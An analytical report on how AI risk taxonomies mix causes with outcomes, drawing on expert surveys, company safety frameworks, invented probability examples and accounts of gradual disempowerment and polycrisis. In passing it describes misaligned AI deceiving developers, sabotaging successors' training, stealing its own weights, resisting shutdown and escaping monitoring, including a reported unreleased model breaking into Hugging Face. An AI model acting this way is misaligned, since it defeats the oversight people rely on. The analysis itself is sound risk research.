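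The researchers disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely and had little confidence in their answers. The option for other scenarios had the highest median, at 20%. This differs from the car experiment, where people gave too little weight to whatever the diagram left out. The researchers seem to have known that the list was incomplete. But an even split across six options would give each about 17%, so a median of 20% is also close to what someone with no idea would write. The survey is weak evidence for ranking the dangers, and it is now more than five years old.

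### Is an AI race the most likely cause?

The *Overview* claims that failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. It gives no probability, and the claim can mean different things.

It could mean that most catastrophes would involve a race. In the invented example at the start of this section, worlds with a race account for 10.8 of the 11.2 points, so a race is present in 96% of catastrophes. This share is high partly because races are so common in the example. Even if a race made no difference to the risk, one would still be present in 90% of catastrophes.

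It could also mean that stopping races would prevent more catastrophes than any other measure. This reading is more useful and fits the words "failure to stop" better. In the example, ending the race removes 7.2 of the 11.2 points, or 64%. But removing another necessary condition might do as much or more. If every one of these catastrophes also required an AI system that its developers could not control, solving the control problem would remove all 11.2 points. The two shares, 64% and 100%, add up to more than 100% because many catastrophes require both conditions.

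Because the causes in a mixed list need not exclude each other, "the most likely cause" does not pick out a single one. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a race as an upstream cause of accidents and rogue AI, which is a good reason to expect it to have a large effect. But they also say that severe malicious use, another of their four categories, could destabilise society and make other risks more likely. To show that a race matters most, they would need to estimate how strong each effect is.

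In the Delphi study, experts gave competitive dynamics a lower chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities, weapons or power centralization, but this is not a fair test of the claim. The study covers five years and includes financial disasters, while the claim is only about existential catastrophes. Some of the experts may also have counted race-driven disasters under the other entries. Competitive dynamics might have come first if they had all scored it by everything it contributes to, and close to last if they had all left out what other entries cover. The claim remains plausible, but no measurement supports it.

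### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have compared estimates from a mixed list of AI risks with estimates from an unmixed one, so the evidence for an effect is indirect. Psychologists have measured how dividing a list changes the probabilities people assign, but with questions about subjects such as car trouble. The Delphi comments show that AI experts scored drivers by different rules, but not how much this changed the averages.

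Researchers could test this directly by randomly dividing a panel of experts into two groups. One group would estimate the likelihood of each of the 24 MIT subdomains. The other would do the same for a short list of mutually exclusive end states, such as extinction, permanent dictatorship and a lasting loss of control without extinction, plus "other" and "none of these". Both groups would also estimate the overall chance of any catastrophe. If the group with the mixed list gave higher overall estimates, the list would be changing their beliefs. If the overall estimates agreed and only the sums of the entries differed, the problem would be how readers add up the results.

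Experts could also estimate the overlaps directly. Koessler and Schuett describe cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate the probability of each event on its own and then its probability if one of the others happens. Software checks whether the answers are consistent and shows which events tend to occur together. For competitive dynamics, experts would estimate how likely each harm is if there is a race, which is clearer than asking about harm "from" a race. But with 24 risks, each expert would have to make 24 × 23 = 552 conditional estimates in addition to the original 24, so researchers would probably have to limit the exercise to a few drivers and end states.

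## Did mixed lists change which risks get priority?

People use likelihood estimates to decide what to work on. A driver and an end state on the same list compete for the same money and attention. There are good arguments for and against letting them compete.

The argument for listing drivers is that people can often change them. The *Overview* calls its four categories risk sources "that warrant intervention" and makes separate suggestions for each. Against malicious use, it suggests improving biosecurity, restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable for damage. Against an AI race, it recommends safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For organisational risks, it recommends audits, several layers of defence and better information security, and for rogue AIs, mostly research. A list of end states would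 lead to these suggestions less directly, because preventing extinction requires acting on its possible causes.

The argument against mixed lists is that ranking a driver alongside its possible outcomes misstates the value of acting on it. An AI race could contribute to several outcomes, so slowing it would lower several risks at once. A reader who compares the race with only one of those outcomes will undervalue slowing it.

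### A treaty or a research programme?

Suppose again, with invented figures, that an AI race is 90% likely and affects three catastrophes, no two of which can happen together. A government can pay for one of two measures. A treaty would lower the probability of a race from 90% to 60%. A research programme on controlling AI systems would cut the probability of losing control by 30%, whether or not there is a race.

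| End state | With a race | Without a race | Now | After the treaty | After the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 12% | 4% | 11.2% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| World war | 6% | 2% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 5% | 3% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Any of the three | 23% | 9% | 21.6% | 17.4% | 18.2% |

The research lowers the risk of loss of control by 3.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the treaty. But the treaty also makes war and dictatorship less likely, so it lowers total risk by 4.2 points and is the better choice.

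A separate entry for "AI race" would help the government only if experts scored it by the extra risk the race adds, which is 12.6 percentage points here. As in the earlier example, other ways of counting would give very different scores, in this case 0% or 20.7%.

The treaty's advantage also depends on how much it lowers the probability of a race. Each percentage point it removes lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.14 points, so it has to remove 24 points to match the research. If it removed only 10, it would reduce the risk less than half as much as the research. A driver with many effects can therefore be a poor target if nobody knows how to change it.

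Ending a race could also do harm. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If the chance of dictatorship without a race were 10% instead of 3%, the treaty would remove only 2.1 points and the research would be the better choice. To compare the two measures, the government has to estimate how each one changes each end state, which a single ranking of drivers and end states does not show.

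### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

AI companies have had to choose which risks to prioritize. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind plans to prevent significant harm to humanity. It names four areas of risk and concentrates on two of them.

| Area | What happens | Key driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, for example by attacking critical infrastructure | The user is an adversary |
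| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers it knows to be wrong | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | An AI system does harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that needs maintenance | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and similar conditions |

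Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of measure that would help and name the driver separately from the harm, so theirs is not a mixed list. They say that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They expect that combining the measures for each area will still be useful in such cases.

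"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sets mistakes aside, arguing that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. Its threshold for severe harm is so high that even the Bhopal gas leak would not count as a counterexample. But Bhopal does show a weakness in the argument, because the plant had safety equipment that managers let lapse under financial pressure. If a race puts similar pressure on AI developers, their testing may suffer too. The case for setting mistakes aside therefore depends partly on controlling race pressure, which is a structural risk.

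Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for two reasons. Each risk often needs its own approach, and an AI developer has less power over these risks because they often require new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues also think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. New international institutions would rarely qualify.

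The paper does discuss structural causes. It says that technical solutions are only half of the picture, and that the industry needs shared standards to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Some technical work could help too, because if developers learn to align a model to any chosen target, regulators could require models to follow loosely worded rules. Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's authors, and Zwetsloot had argued in 2019 that analysts neglect structural causes, so at least one author was very familiar with the argument for giving them priority.

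### What the companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describe which dangerous capabilities each company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

| Company | Version | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
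| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment |

Anthropic's version was still current in mid-November 2026. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its framework, but in September it was still using the framework's thresholds to assess Astra, a powerful model it was preparing to release.

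Listing a risk can be expensive for the company. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, not only before release. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded to both events by pausing some training for two weeks, putting its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, and expanding its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

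Whatever ranks lower gets less protection. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had underestimated the model that escaped and so was not monitoring it.

None of the three companies has a category for competition, diffusion of responsibility or enfeeblement, but all three include one driver, AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI reasons that faster research could produce new capabilities and risks more quickly than people can deal with them. Anthropic writes that such AI could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. This is the argument for the treaty in the example above, applied to a technical driver. These companies do give priority to a driver when it is a capability of their own models.

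The frameworks also separate drivers from outcomes better than most taxonomies do. OpenAI's table has separate columns for the capability, the harm it could lead to and the safeguards. In the biology row, for instance, the capability is helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the harm is more frequent terrorist attacks.

### Sudden harm and gradual harm

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

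1. *Plausible*: there is a causal pathway to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent or undo it.

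The fifth criterion favours sudden harm, but the word "or" also allows gradual harm that is irreversible. Enfeeblement could meet it if people had lost the skills to take tasks back from AI. It would be less likely to meet two of the other criteria, because a society could lose its skills without thousands of deaths or an economic loss, and testing a model does not show how much people depend on it. OpenAI has not published an assessment of enfeeblement, so this application of the criteria is the report's own.

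Anthropic puts more weight on irreversibility. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which could happen slowly. Its threshold for misaligned systems covers sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For example, an AI system might interfere with the training of its successors years before anyone was hurt. The threshold for automated research focuses more on speed, referring to "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

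Google DeepMind (2025) said in September, when it announced version 3.0 of its framework, that it designed the framework to address risks in proportion to their severity. Shah and colleagues explain that for most risks, a developer can wait to see what goes wrong before deciding what to do, but for the most severe ones it can't. This is a good reason to prepare early for an engineered pandemic, but a weaker reason to postpone work on gradual harms, because some of them may be hard to reverse by the time they are obvious.

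The companies also disagree about whether to track persuasion and manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its framework. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with persuasion through its other rules, which include a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation", which it defines as the misuse of powerful manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes contexts. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for this, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

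The two decisions show how much the framing of persuasion matters. A company can test a model and restrict access to it if the risk is one person using it to manipulate others, but no single company can fix a society in which people gradually stop agreeing on facts.

### What experts thought would work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that AI companies could take. The experts judged each measure against four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The first three are outcomes, the fourth is a kind of weapon, and none is a driver such as competition.

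Eight measures stood out across all four risks. For each one, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce a risk.

| Measure | Agreement across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
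| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Outside checks on how companies test for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% |
| Red lines set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |

Most of these measures act well before the harm, by changing how a company finds out about problems and who can stop it. This may explain why they seem useful against such different outcomes. Agreement varied least for whistleblower protections, by 9 points, and most for filtering, by 33. This fits the idea that a measure inside an organisation helps regardless of what goes wrong, while a filter helps mainly with requests it can recognise as dangerous.

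The survey therefore mildly supports sorting risks by outcome and then looking for measures that help with several of them. Its percentages show how many experts thought a measure would work, not how much risk it would remove. The survey does not test the treaty example, because all 27 measures are steps for companies to take and the experts could not compare them with an international agreement to slow a race. They also assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. This removes much of the competitive pressure, since a company loses less by acting cautiously if its rivals have to do the same. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry.

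### Why structural risks have no category

Nothing shows that mixed lists caused the companies to leave structural risks out of their frameworks. OpenAI says that its five criteria drew partly on Meta's framework for frontier AI, which suggests that companies learn from one another. Google DeepMind set structural risks aside even though its consistent scheme had a separate area for them. In the Delphi study, by contrast, experts who rated a mixed list put competitive dynamics among the most severe risks. Whether a list is mixed therefore does not by itself determine how much concern or priority a driver gets.

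**Limited power.** Shah and colleagues give this reason, and Anthropic's policy supports it. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic's table has no row for competition, but competition changed the commitments attached to every row. Similarly, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully increase and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

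The companies' limited power would also explain why they raise the subject with governments. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists workforce and economic transition among its priorities, although its framework does not cover them. But a company controls its own part in a race. OpenAI, for example, slowed its training in August 2026. A framework could limit how quickly a company releases models, or require it to record when competition shortened a safety test. Limited power does not explain why a company would leave out such measures.

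OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable, which excludes some sudden dangers too. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study how nuclear weapons are made without classified information. A nuclear explosion is sudden, so a preference for sudden harm cannot explain that decision. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess".

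Companies keep some risk categories that are hard to measure. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If the effective computing power behind AI models normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold in a year at double speed. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, but it still kept a threshold for automated research. Measuring how much a race adds to risk would be harder still, though being hard to measure does not always exclude a category.

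**Law** explains the least. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and Constantin reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates to that December. The EU didn't pass the AI Act until 2024. Both companies also deal with legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The risks in the AI Act include discrimination and harm to democracy, so copying the law would have given the companies longer lists. Law may still have some influence, because OpenAI considers legal and policy requirements when it decides which risks to track.

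Companies have a commercial motive to treat competition as a problem for others to solve, because slowing a race costs them sales and perhaps their position in the market. OpenAI also has an interest in describing competition as a protection against concentrated power, although that does not make the argument wrong. The companies do accept some costly safeguards, such as OpenAI's monitoring, but these also protect their own computers and reputations, so accepting them does not show that a company would accept similar costs to slow a race. The published frameworks don't show how much this motive mattered. Internal records might, if they included a proposal for a competition category and the company's reasons for rejecting it.

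## Did the lists hide slow failures that build up from several causes?

Readers are most likely to overlook a slow failure with several causes if a list puts those causes in separate entries and leaves out how one leads to the next.

### One failure, link by link

Suppose several companies sell electricity in the same country. The example is invented, but most of the reasons each step leads to the next come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

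1. *Competitive pressure.* One company lets an AI system decide which power stations to run and what to charge, and it undercuts its rivals.
2. *Automation of decisions.* The rivals buy similar systems to keep up. The systems react to one another within seconds, so a company whose staff checked every decision would lose money.
3. *No accountable owner.* A large blackout follows. Each company can show that its own system responded sensibly to what the others did, so nobody is clearly at fault and nobody has to change anything.
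4. *Loss of skill.* The engineers who used to balance supply and demand retire. The companies don't train replacements for work that machines do better.
5. *Dependence.* The AI systems redesign the network until it is too fast and complicated for people to run.
6. *Inability to reverse.* The systems start cutting power to homes because automated factories pay more. The government wants to switch them off, but that would leave the country without electricity for months.

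The same thing could happen to food supply, finance and defence at the same time, and the result would then be a catastrophe.

Some links also feed back into earlier ones. As engineers lose their skills, companies have more reason to hand the next decision to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar loop in war, in which AI speeds up combat, commanders cannot keep pace, and armies hand still more decisions to AI.

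The third link is the weakest, because a regulator could order changes after a blackout without finding anyone to blame. It is also the only link missing from the *Overview*'s story of an autonomous economy. The Production Web story in TASRA includes every link except loss of skill, which appears only in the comparison with ants.

### Where the lists put each link

In this table, "text only" means that the work describes the link but has no category for it.

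| Link | Eight-item list (2022) | *Overview* | TASRA | MIT subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Text only | AI race | Text only | Competitive dynamics |
| Automation of decisions | Part of enfeeblement | Automated economy; automated warfare | Text only | Part of loss of human agency and autonomy |
| No accountable owner | No category | Text only, about military leaders | Diffusion of responsibility | Split between governance failure and lack of transparency |
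| Loss of skill | Enfeeblement | Text only | Text only, as a comparison | Part of loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Dependence | Part of enfeeblement | Text only | Text only | Overreliance, mainly by individual users |
| Inability to reverse | Partly value lock-in | Text only | Text only | No category |
| The whole sequence | Enfeeblement | AI race | Diffusion of responsibility | Loss of human agency and autonomy |

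Of the 24 cells in the first six rows, five contain a category that fits the link, seven contain one that covers it only partly or together with something else, and twelve have no category. But at least ten of those twelve links appear somewhere in the text. Another reader might classify a few cells differently, but the lists would still have more gaps than matching categories.

The last row shows where the failure as a whole would most likely fall in each list. It could appear as an end state in the eight-item list and the MIT list, as a driver in the *Overview*, and as a question of accountability in TASRA. Someone who compared only the category names would have no reason to think that "AI race" in one list and "enfeeblement" in another could refer to the same event.

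Irreversibility turns an expensive mistake into a catastrophe, but none of the lists has a category by that name. Value lock-in comes closest. Hendrycks and Mazeika include cases in which groups get stuck in a bad situation that is hard to escape, which describes the electricity grid fairly well, but the name suggests only that somebody's values have become permanent. The lists have a good reason for this gap, since irreversibility is a property of other harms and so fits awkwardly on a list of dangers.

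None of the lists shows how the links connect either. The arrows in TASRA's decision tree lead from one question to the next, not from cause to effect, and *The AI risk repository* leaves out interactions between risks.

Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that such connections can hide a risk as well as make it bigger. The example is governments and companies that ask language models for help with planning and strategy:

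1. The problems are so hard that people struggle to recognise bad advice.
2. Organisations that notice no mistakes trust the models more and check them less.
3. They use the models for more decisions, and others copy them.

Each piece of bad advice seems to do a small, separate harm, but the loop makes the total harm grow faster over time. When Pilditch wrote in early 2024, there was little evidence that models were good at such tasks, but they have improved greatly since. Pilditch acknowledges that the same loop could do good if models give better advice than people. But good advice could still leave people less able to plan for themselves, so it would not break the links from automation to dependence.

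### What was in the text

Hendrycks and colleagues do connect their four categories. About one page of the *Overview*, out of more than forty, explains how they can "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another". It gives three main examples:

- A race leads a company to spend less on information security. One of its AI systems leaks, and somebody uses it to do harm.
- A race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety. AI systems improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and increases the competitive pressure. The company releases a powerful system and loses control of it.
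- A military race produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, so a later loss of control kills more people.

The three examples involve relationships that a list of four names doesn't show. In the first, each step makes the next more likely. The second contains a loop. In the third, the race affects how bad the outcome is, but not necessarily how likely it is.

All three examples end in misuse or loss of control, which could happen suddenly. Only one sentence on that page describes the slow pathway, in which much faster automation of the economy could lead to "eroded human control and enfeeblement, an existential risk". The fuller argument about enfeeblement is in the chapter on the AI race, and the executive summary mentions dependence on AI systems as a possible result of competition between companies.

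Some of the suggestions in the *Overview* would also help with the slow pathway. In its chapter on the AI race, the *Overview* recommends that people keep oversight of important decisions. In its chapter on rogue AIs, it advises against using AI where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, as in critical infrastructure, and proposes an international off-switch. In the electricity example, these measures would act on the second, fifth and sixth links. But a reader who looked up only the AI race chapter, which describes the slow pathway, would miss the two measures that keep a shutdown possible. Neither chapter includes a way to preserve human skills.

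Critch and Russell describe a slow failure from beginning to end in the Production Web story. To explain what regulation could do, they compare algorithms with lead in food. Small amounts of lead slowly damage people's mental health, although nobody could notice the lead in any single meal. American regulators test food for lead, but in 2023 the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms.

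The pathway was therefore published twice in June 2023. The category names mostly left it out, and names can matter more than text when people reuse a list. For example, the eight-item list is recorded in the MIT database as covering loss of human agency, but the *Overview* is not.

That example also counts against the idea that mixing drivers, mechanisms and end states hides slow failures. The mixed list, with enfeeblement at its top level, showed where a slow failure ends more clearly than the *Overview* did. The *Overview*, which sorts by cause, better explained how such a failure develops.

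No study seems to have measured whether lists make readers overlook slow failures. Researchers could test this by giving one group only the category names and another the names plus a page on how the categories connect, then asking both to describe how AI could cause a catastrophe. If both groups described mainly sudden disasters, the lists would not be the cause of the oversight.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

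Some philosophers have since made the accumulation of harms their main subject. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that people usually imagine an existential catastrophe from AI as one abrupt event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, writes of "a single decisive event". The standard example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make more of them. Kasirzadeh, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one:

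1. The economy, politics and the military are closely connected, so a disturbance in one can spread to the others.
2. Many AI systems cause smaller harms in different places. These harms amplify one another.
3. Societies partly recover from each disruption, but they gradually become more fragile.
4. Past some threshold, a further shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
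|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems with local effects |
| How it spreads | Quickly, to almost everything | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| How it develops | It accelerates in one direction | Disruptions build up and weaken society |

A thought experiment set in 2040 shows how several slow-building problems could combine into a catastrophe. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust what they are told, so it is hard to restore order, and countries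 are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh says that existing classifications suffer from a "risk fragmentation problem". Some frameworks cover social and ethical harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while others cover catastrophic or existential risks. Because people use them separately, nobody may be watching how social and ethical harms turn into catastrophic ones. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. Central oversight of the most advanced AI would deal with decisive risks.

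This criticism applies only partly to the lists discussed here. Kasirzadeh's references include neither the *Overview* nor TASRA. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues had already described ongoing harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks as "deeply intertwined", and argued that ignoring the lesser ones could let society drift into danger. Kasirzadeh also names Hendrycks and Mazeika among the writers who do not necessarily hold the decisive view. MIT's merged list includes both kinds of risk, so they are no longer split between frameworks, but it does not show how the harms interact.

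One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing COVID-19, a local outbreak that soon disrupted the whole world. But COVID-19 is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, not that its effects are permanent, and the world economy recovered from it. Connections also allow places that are doing better to send aid.

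The other objection is that nobody can predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity makes the model more realistic than the paperclip example and helps researchers identify what to monitor. This is a good argument for research, but it does not yet help anyone decide when society is close to a threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves how to set thresholds to later work.

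It is hard to tell how much of the collapse in the thought experiment comes from the earlier harms, because a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The accumulative hypothesis also requires a triggering event. In the electricity example nothing collapses, and the government finds that it cannot go back. A gradual slide into enfeeblement therefore does not quite fit the hypothesis, even though it is slow and has several causes.

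### The polycrisis threat model

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a similar argument that does not need a single trigger. A threat model is a systematic account of how something could go wrong, and a polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions set aside the usual reasons for expecting a sudden takeover. Bales then argues, in three parts, that AI could still cause an existential catastrophe.

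AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Bales notes that anyone could lengthen this list artificially, for example by counting Monday's disinformation separately from Tuesday's. The categories therefore have to be natural and useful.

When the harms interact, they will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. In an invented example, a cyberattack alone costs $10 billion and a disinformation campaign alone costs $5 billion. If they happen together, people ignore official instructions, repairs take longer and the attack costs $30 billion, which brings the total to $35 billion instead of $15 billion.

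The extra $20 billion comes from the interaction, and a list has no obvious place for it. Leaving it out understates the damage. Adding it to both entries raises them to $30 billion and $25 billion, and the $55 billion total counts the extra damage twice. Bales warns about this kind of double counting in a footnote.

The main kind of interaction in the model is damage to society's ability to respond to problems. Bales describes four ways in which this could happen:

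- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Dealing with frequent harms uses up money and staff. COVID-19 at times left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich and powerful people can protect themselves, for instance by using private hospitals, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

In the longer version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk equation, this is the ability to cope, and the other terms are divided by it. Anything that reduces it therefore increases every risk on a list. A taxonomy of harms can easily leave it out, because a weaker ability to respond does little visible damage until something else goes wrong.

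The combined harm could become an existential catastrophe in three ways. First, a few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and keep it. Second, competition could lead the most powerful groups to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests or imperfect measures such as GDP. Third, a weakened society could be easier for power-seeking AI systems to take over. All three relax the assumptions about the starting point. Bales allows this because those assumptions limit only how the story begins.

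The second route is close to the electricity example and includes competition, delegation, loss of human skills and great difficulty in going back. Bales cites several earlier accounts of it, including TASRA and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues on existential risks from incremental AI development. They devoted a whole paper to the subject, which suggests they thought earlier work had not described it well enough.

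Bales acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation, and that AI might strengthen cyberdefence or make governments more capable. Bales sets these possibilities aside because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong. A gradual loss of control could also happen without a polycrisis, although Bales thinks a polycrisis would make it more likely. In the electricity example, competition and convenience are enough to cause it, without a wave of disinformation or unemployment first.

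Bales gives no probabilities and argues only that the model is plausible enough to explore. All three parts of the model have to be true, so it can't be more likely than its least likely part. If the first part were 80% likely, the second 50% likely given the first, and the third 10% likely given both, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4%. A 4% chance of an existential catastrophe would justify a lot of research. But showing that the model is plausible enough to explore doesn't establish whether a polycrisis deserves more attention than the dangers that already have their own categories.

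## Can causes be separated from outcomes, and does it help?

The obvious remedy for a list that mixes causes and outcomes is to split it in two, as several groups have done since 2024. The strongest argument against this comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole organisations as well as in faulty parts. Nancy Leveson, who emphasised the poor operating conditions at Bhopal, is one of its leading theorists.

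### The argument from systems safety

Hendrycks and Mazeika drew on Leveson's work in objecting to tracing a failure back to one "root cause". At Bhopal, working back from the gas leak leads to the water and then to the leaking valves, but not to the plant's shortage of money, which helps explain why so many safeguards were out of action on the same night.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed. Their factors include competition, safety culture, the size and budget of the safety team, the judgement of leaders and the cost of safety features. If somebody makes a safety feature cheaper, later designers are more likely to include it, but nobody can point to the accident this prevented. Requiring researchers to link their work directly to one particular failure would therefore exclude some useful work.

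Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, because safety depends on how the parts interact. They also warn against multiplying the small failure probabilities of individual parts and then ignoring the tiny result. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards, and each is out of order 10% of the time. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, all three are out of order together 0.1% of the time:

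0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

Now suppose the plant is short of money 10% of the time. Each safeguard is out of order 82% of the time when money is short and 2% of the time otherwise, which still makes 10% overall. But all three are now out of order together 5.5% of the time, or 55 times as often:

0.10 × 0.82³ + 0.90 × 0.02³ = 0.055

The example is an argument against treating failures as unrelated, but it also shows why a driver needs its own entry. Calculating the 5.5% requires first listing the shortage of money as a condition separate from the safeguards. Kroll and colleagues also separate causes from outcomes, by distinguishing hazards from the losses they can lead to, but they object to the idea that each loss has one cause and one path leading to it.

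Feedback loops are harder to fit into separate lists of causes and outcomes. People who lose skills hand more work to AI and then lose more skills, so enfeeblement belongs on both lists. Adding dates solves the problem, because a loss of skill in one year can cause delegation in the next, but this is easier to show in a diagram than in a list.

### Structure as a perspective

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author question whether "structural" is a type of risk at all. Building on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they use the analogy of preventing avalanches. Any one of many hikers could set one off, and stopping them all is probably very hard, so it may work better to look at how steep the trails are. A steep trail is a possible cause of an avalanche, not a kind of avalanche, so it would be odd to list the two as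 separate dangers.

The essay concludes that it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, because incentives can play a part in any risk. For example, researchers might publish a language model because their reputations depend on publishing, and somebody else might use it to spread misinformation. This is misuse, but it also has a structural cause. It is better to ask how much incentives matter for a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures.

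Other examples involve neither misuse nor accident. AI might help states find each other's hidden nuclear launch sites. Each state would then be less sure that it could strike back after an attack, which would make nuclear war more likely even if every AI system worked as intended.

The essay's author later told a reader who disliked the division into accidents and misuse that the concept now seemed mostly to add confusing abstraction. On this view, things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three. One could label each risk as mostly one of these, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean. A separate comment under the essay recommends a legal scale running from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. That scale is based on what a person knew or should have known, so it leaves out the incentives the essay was about.

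These doubts are a good reason not to have a category called "structural risk". They are a weaker argument against a separate list of causes, because readers can check every outcome against such a list without deciding which cause matters most.

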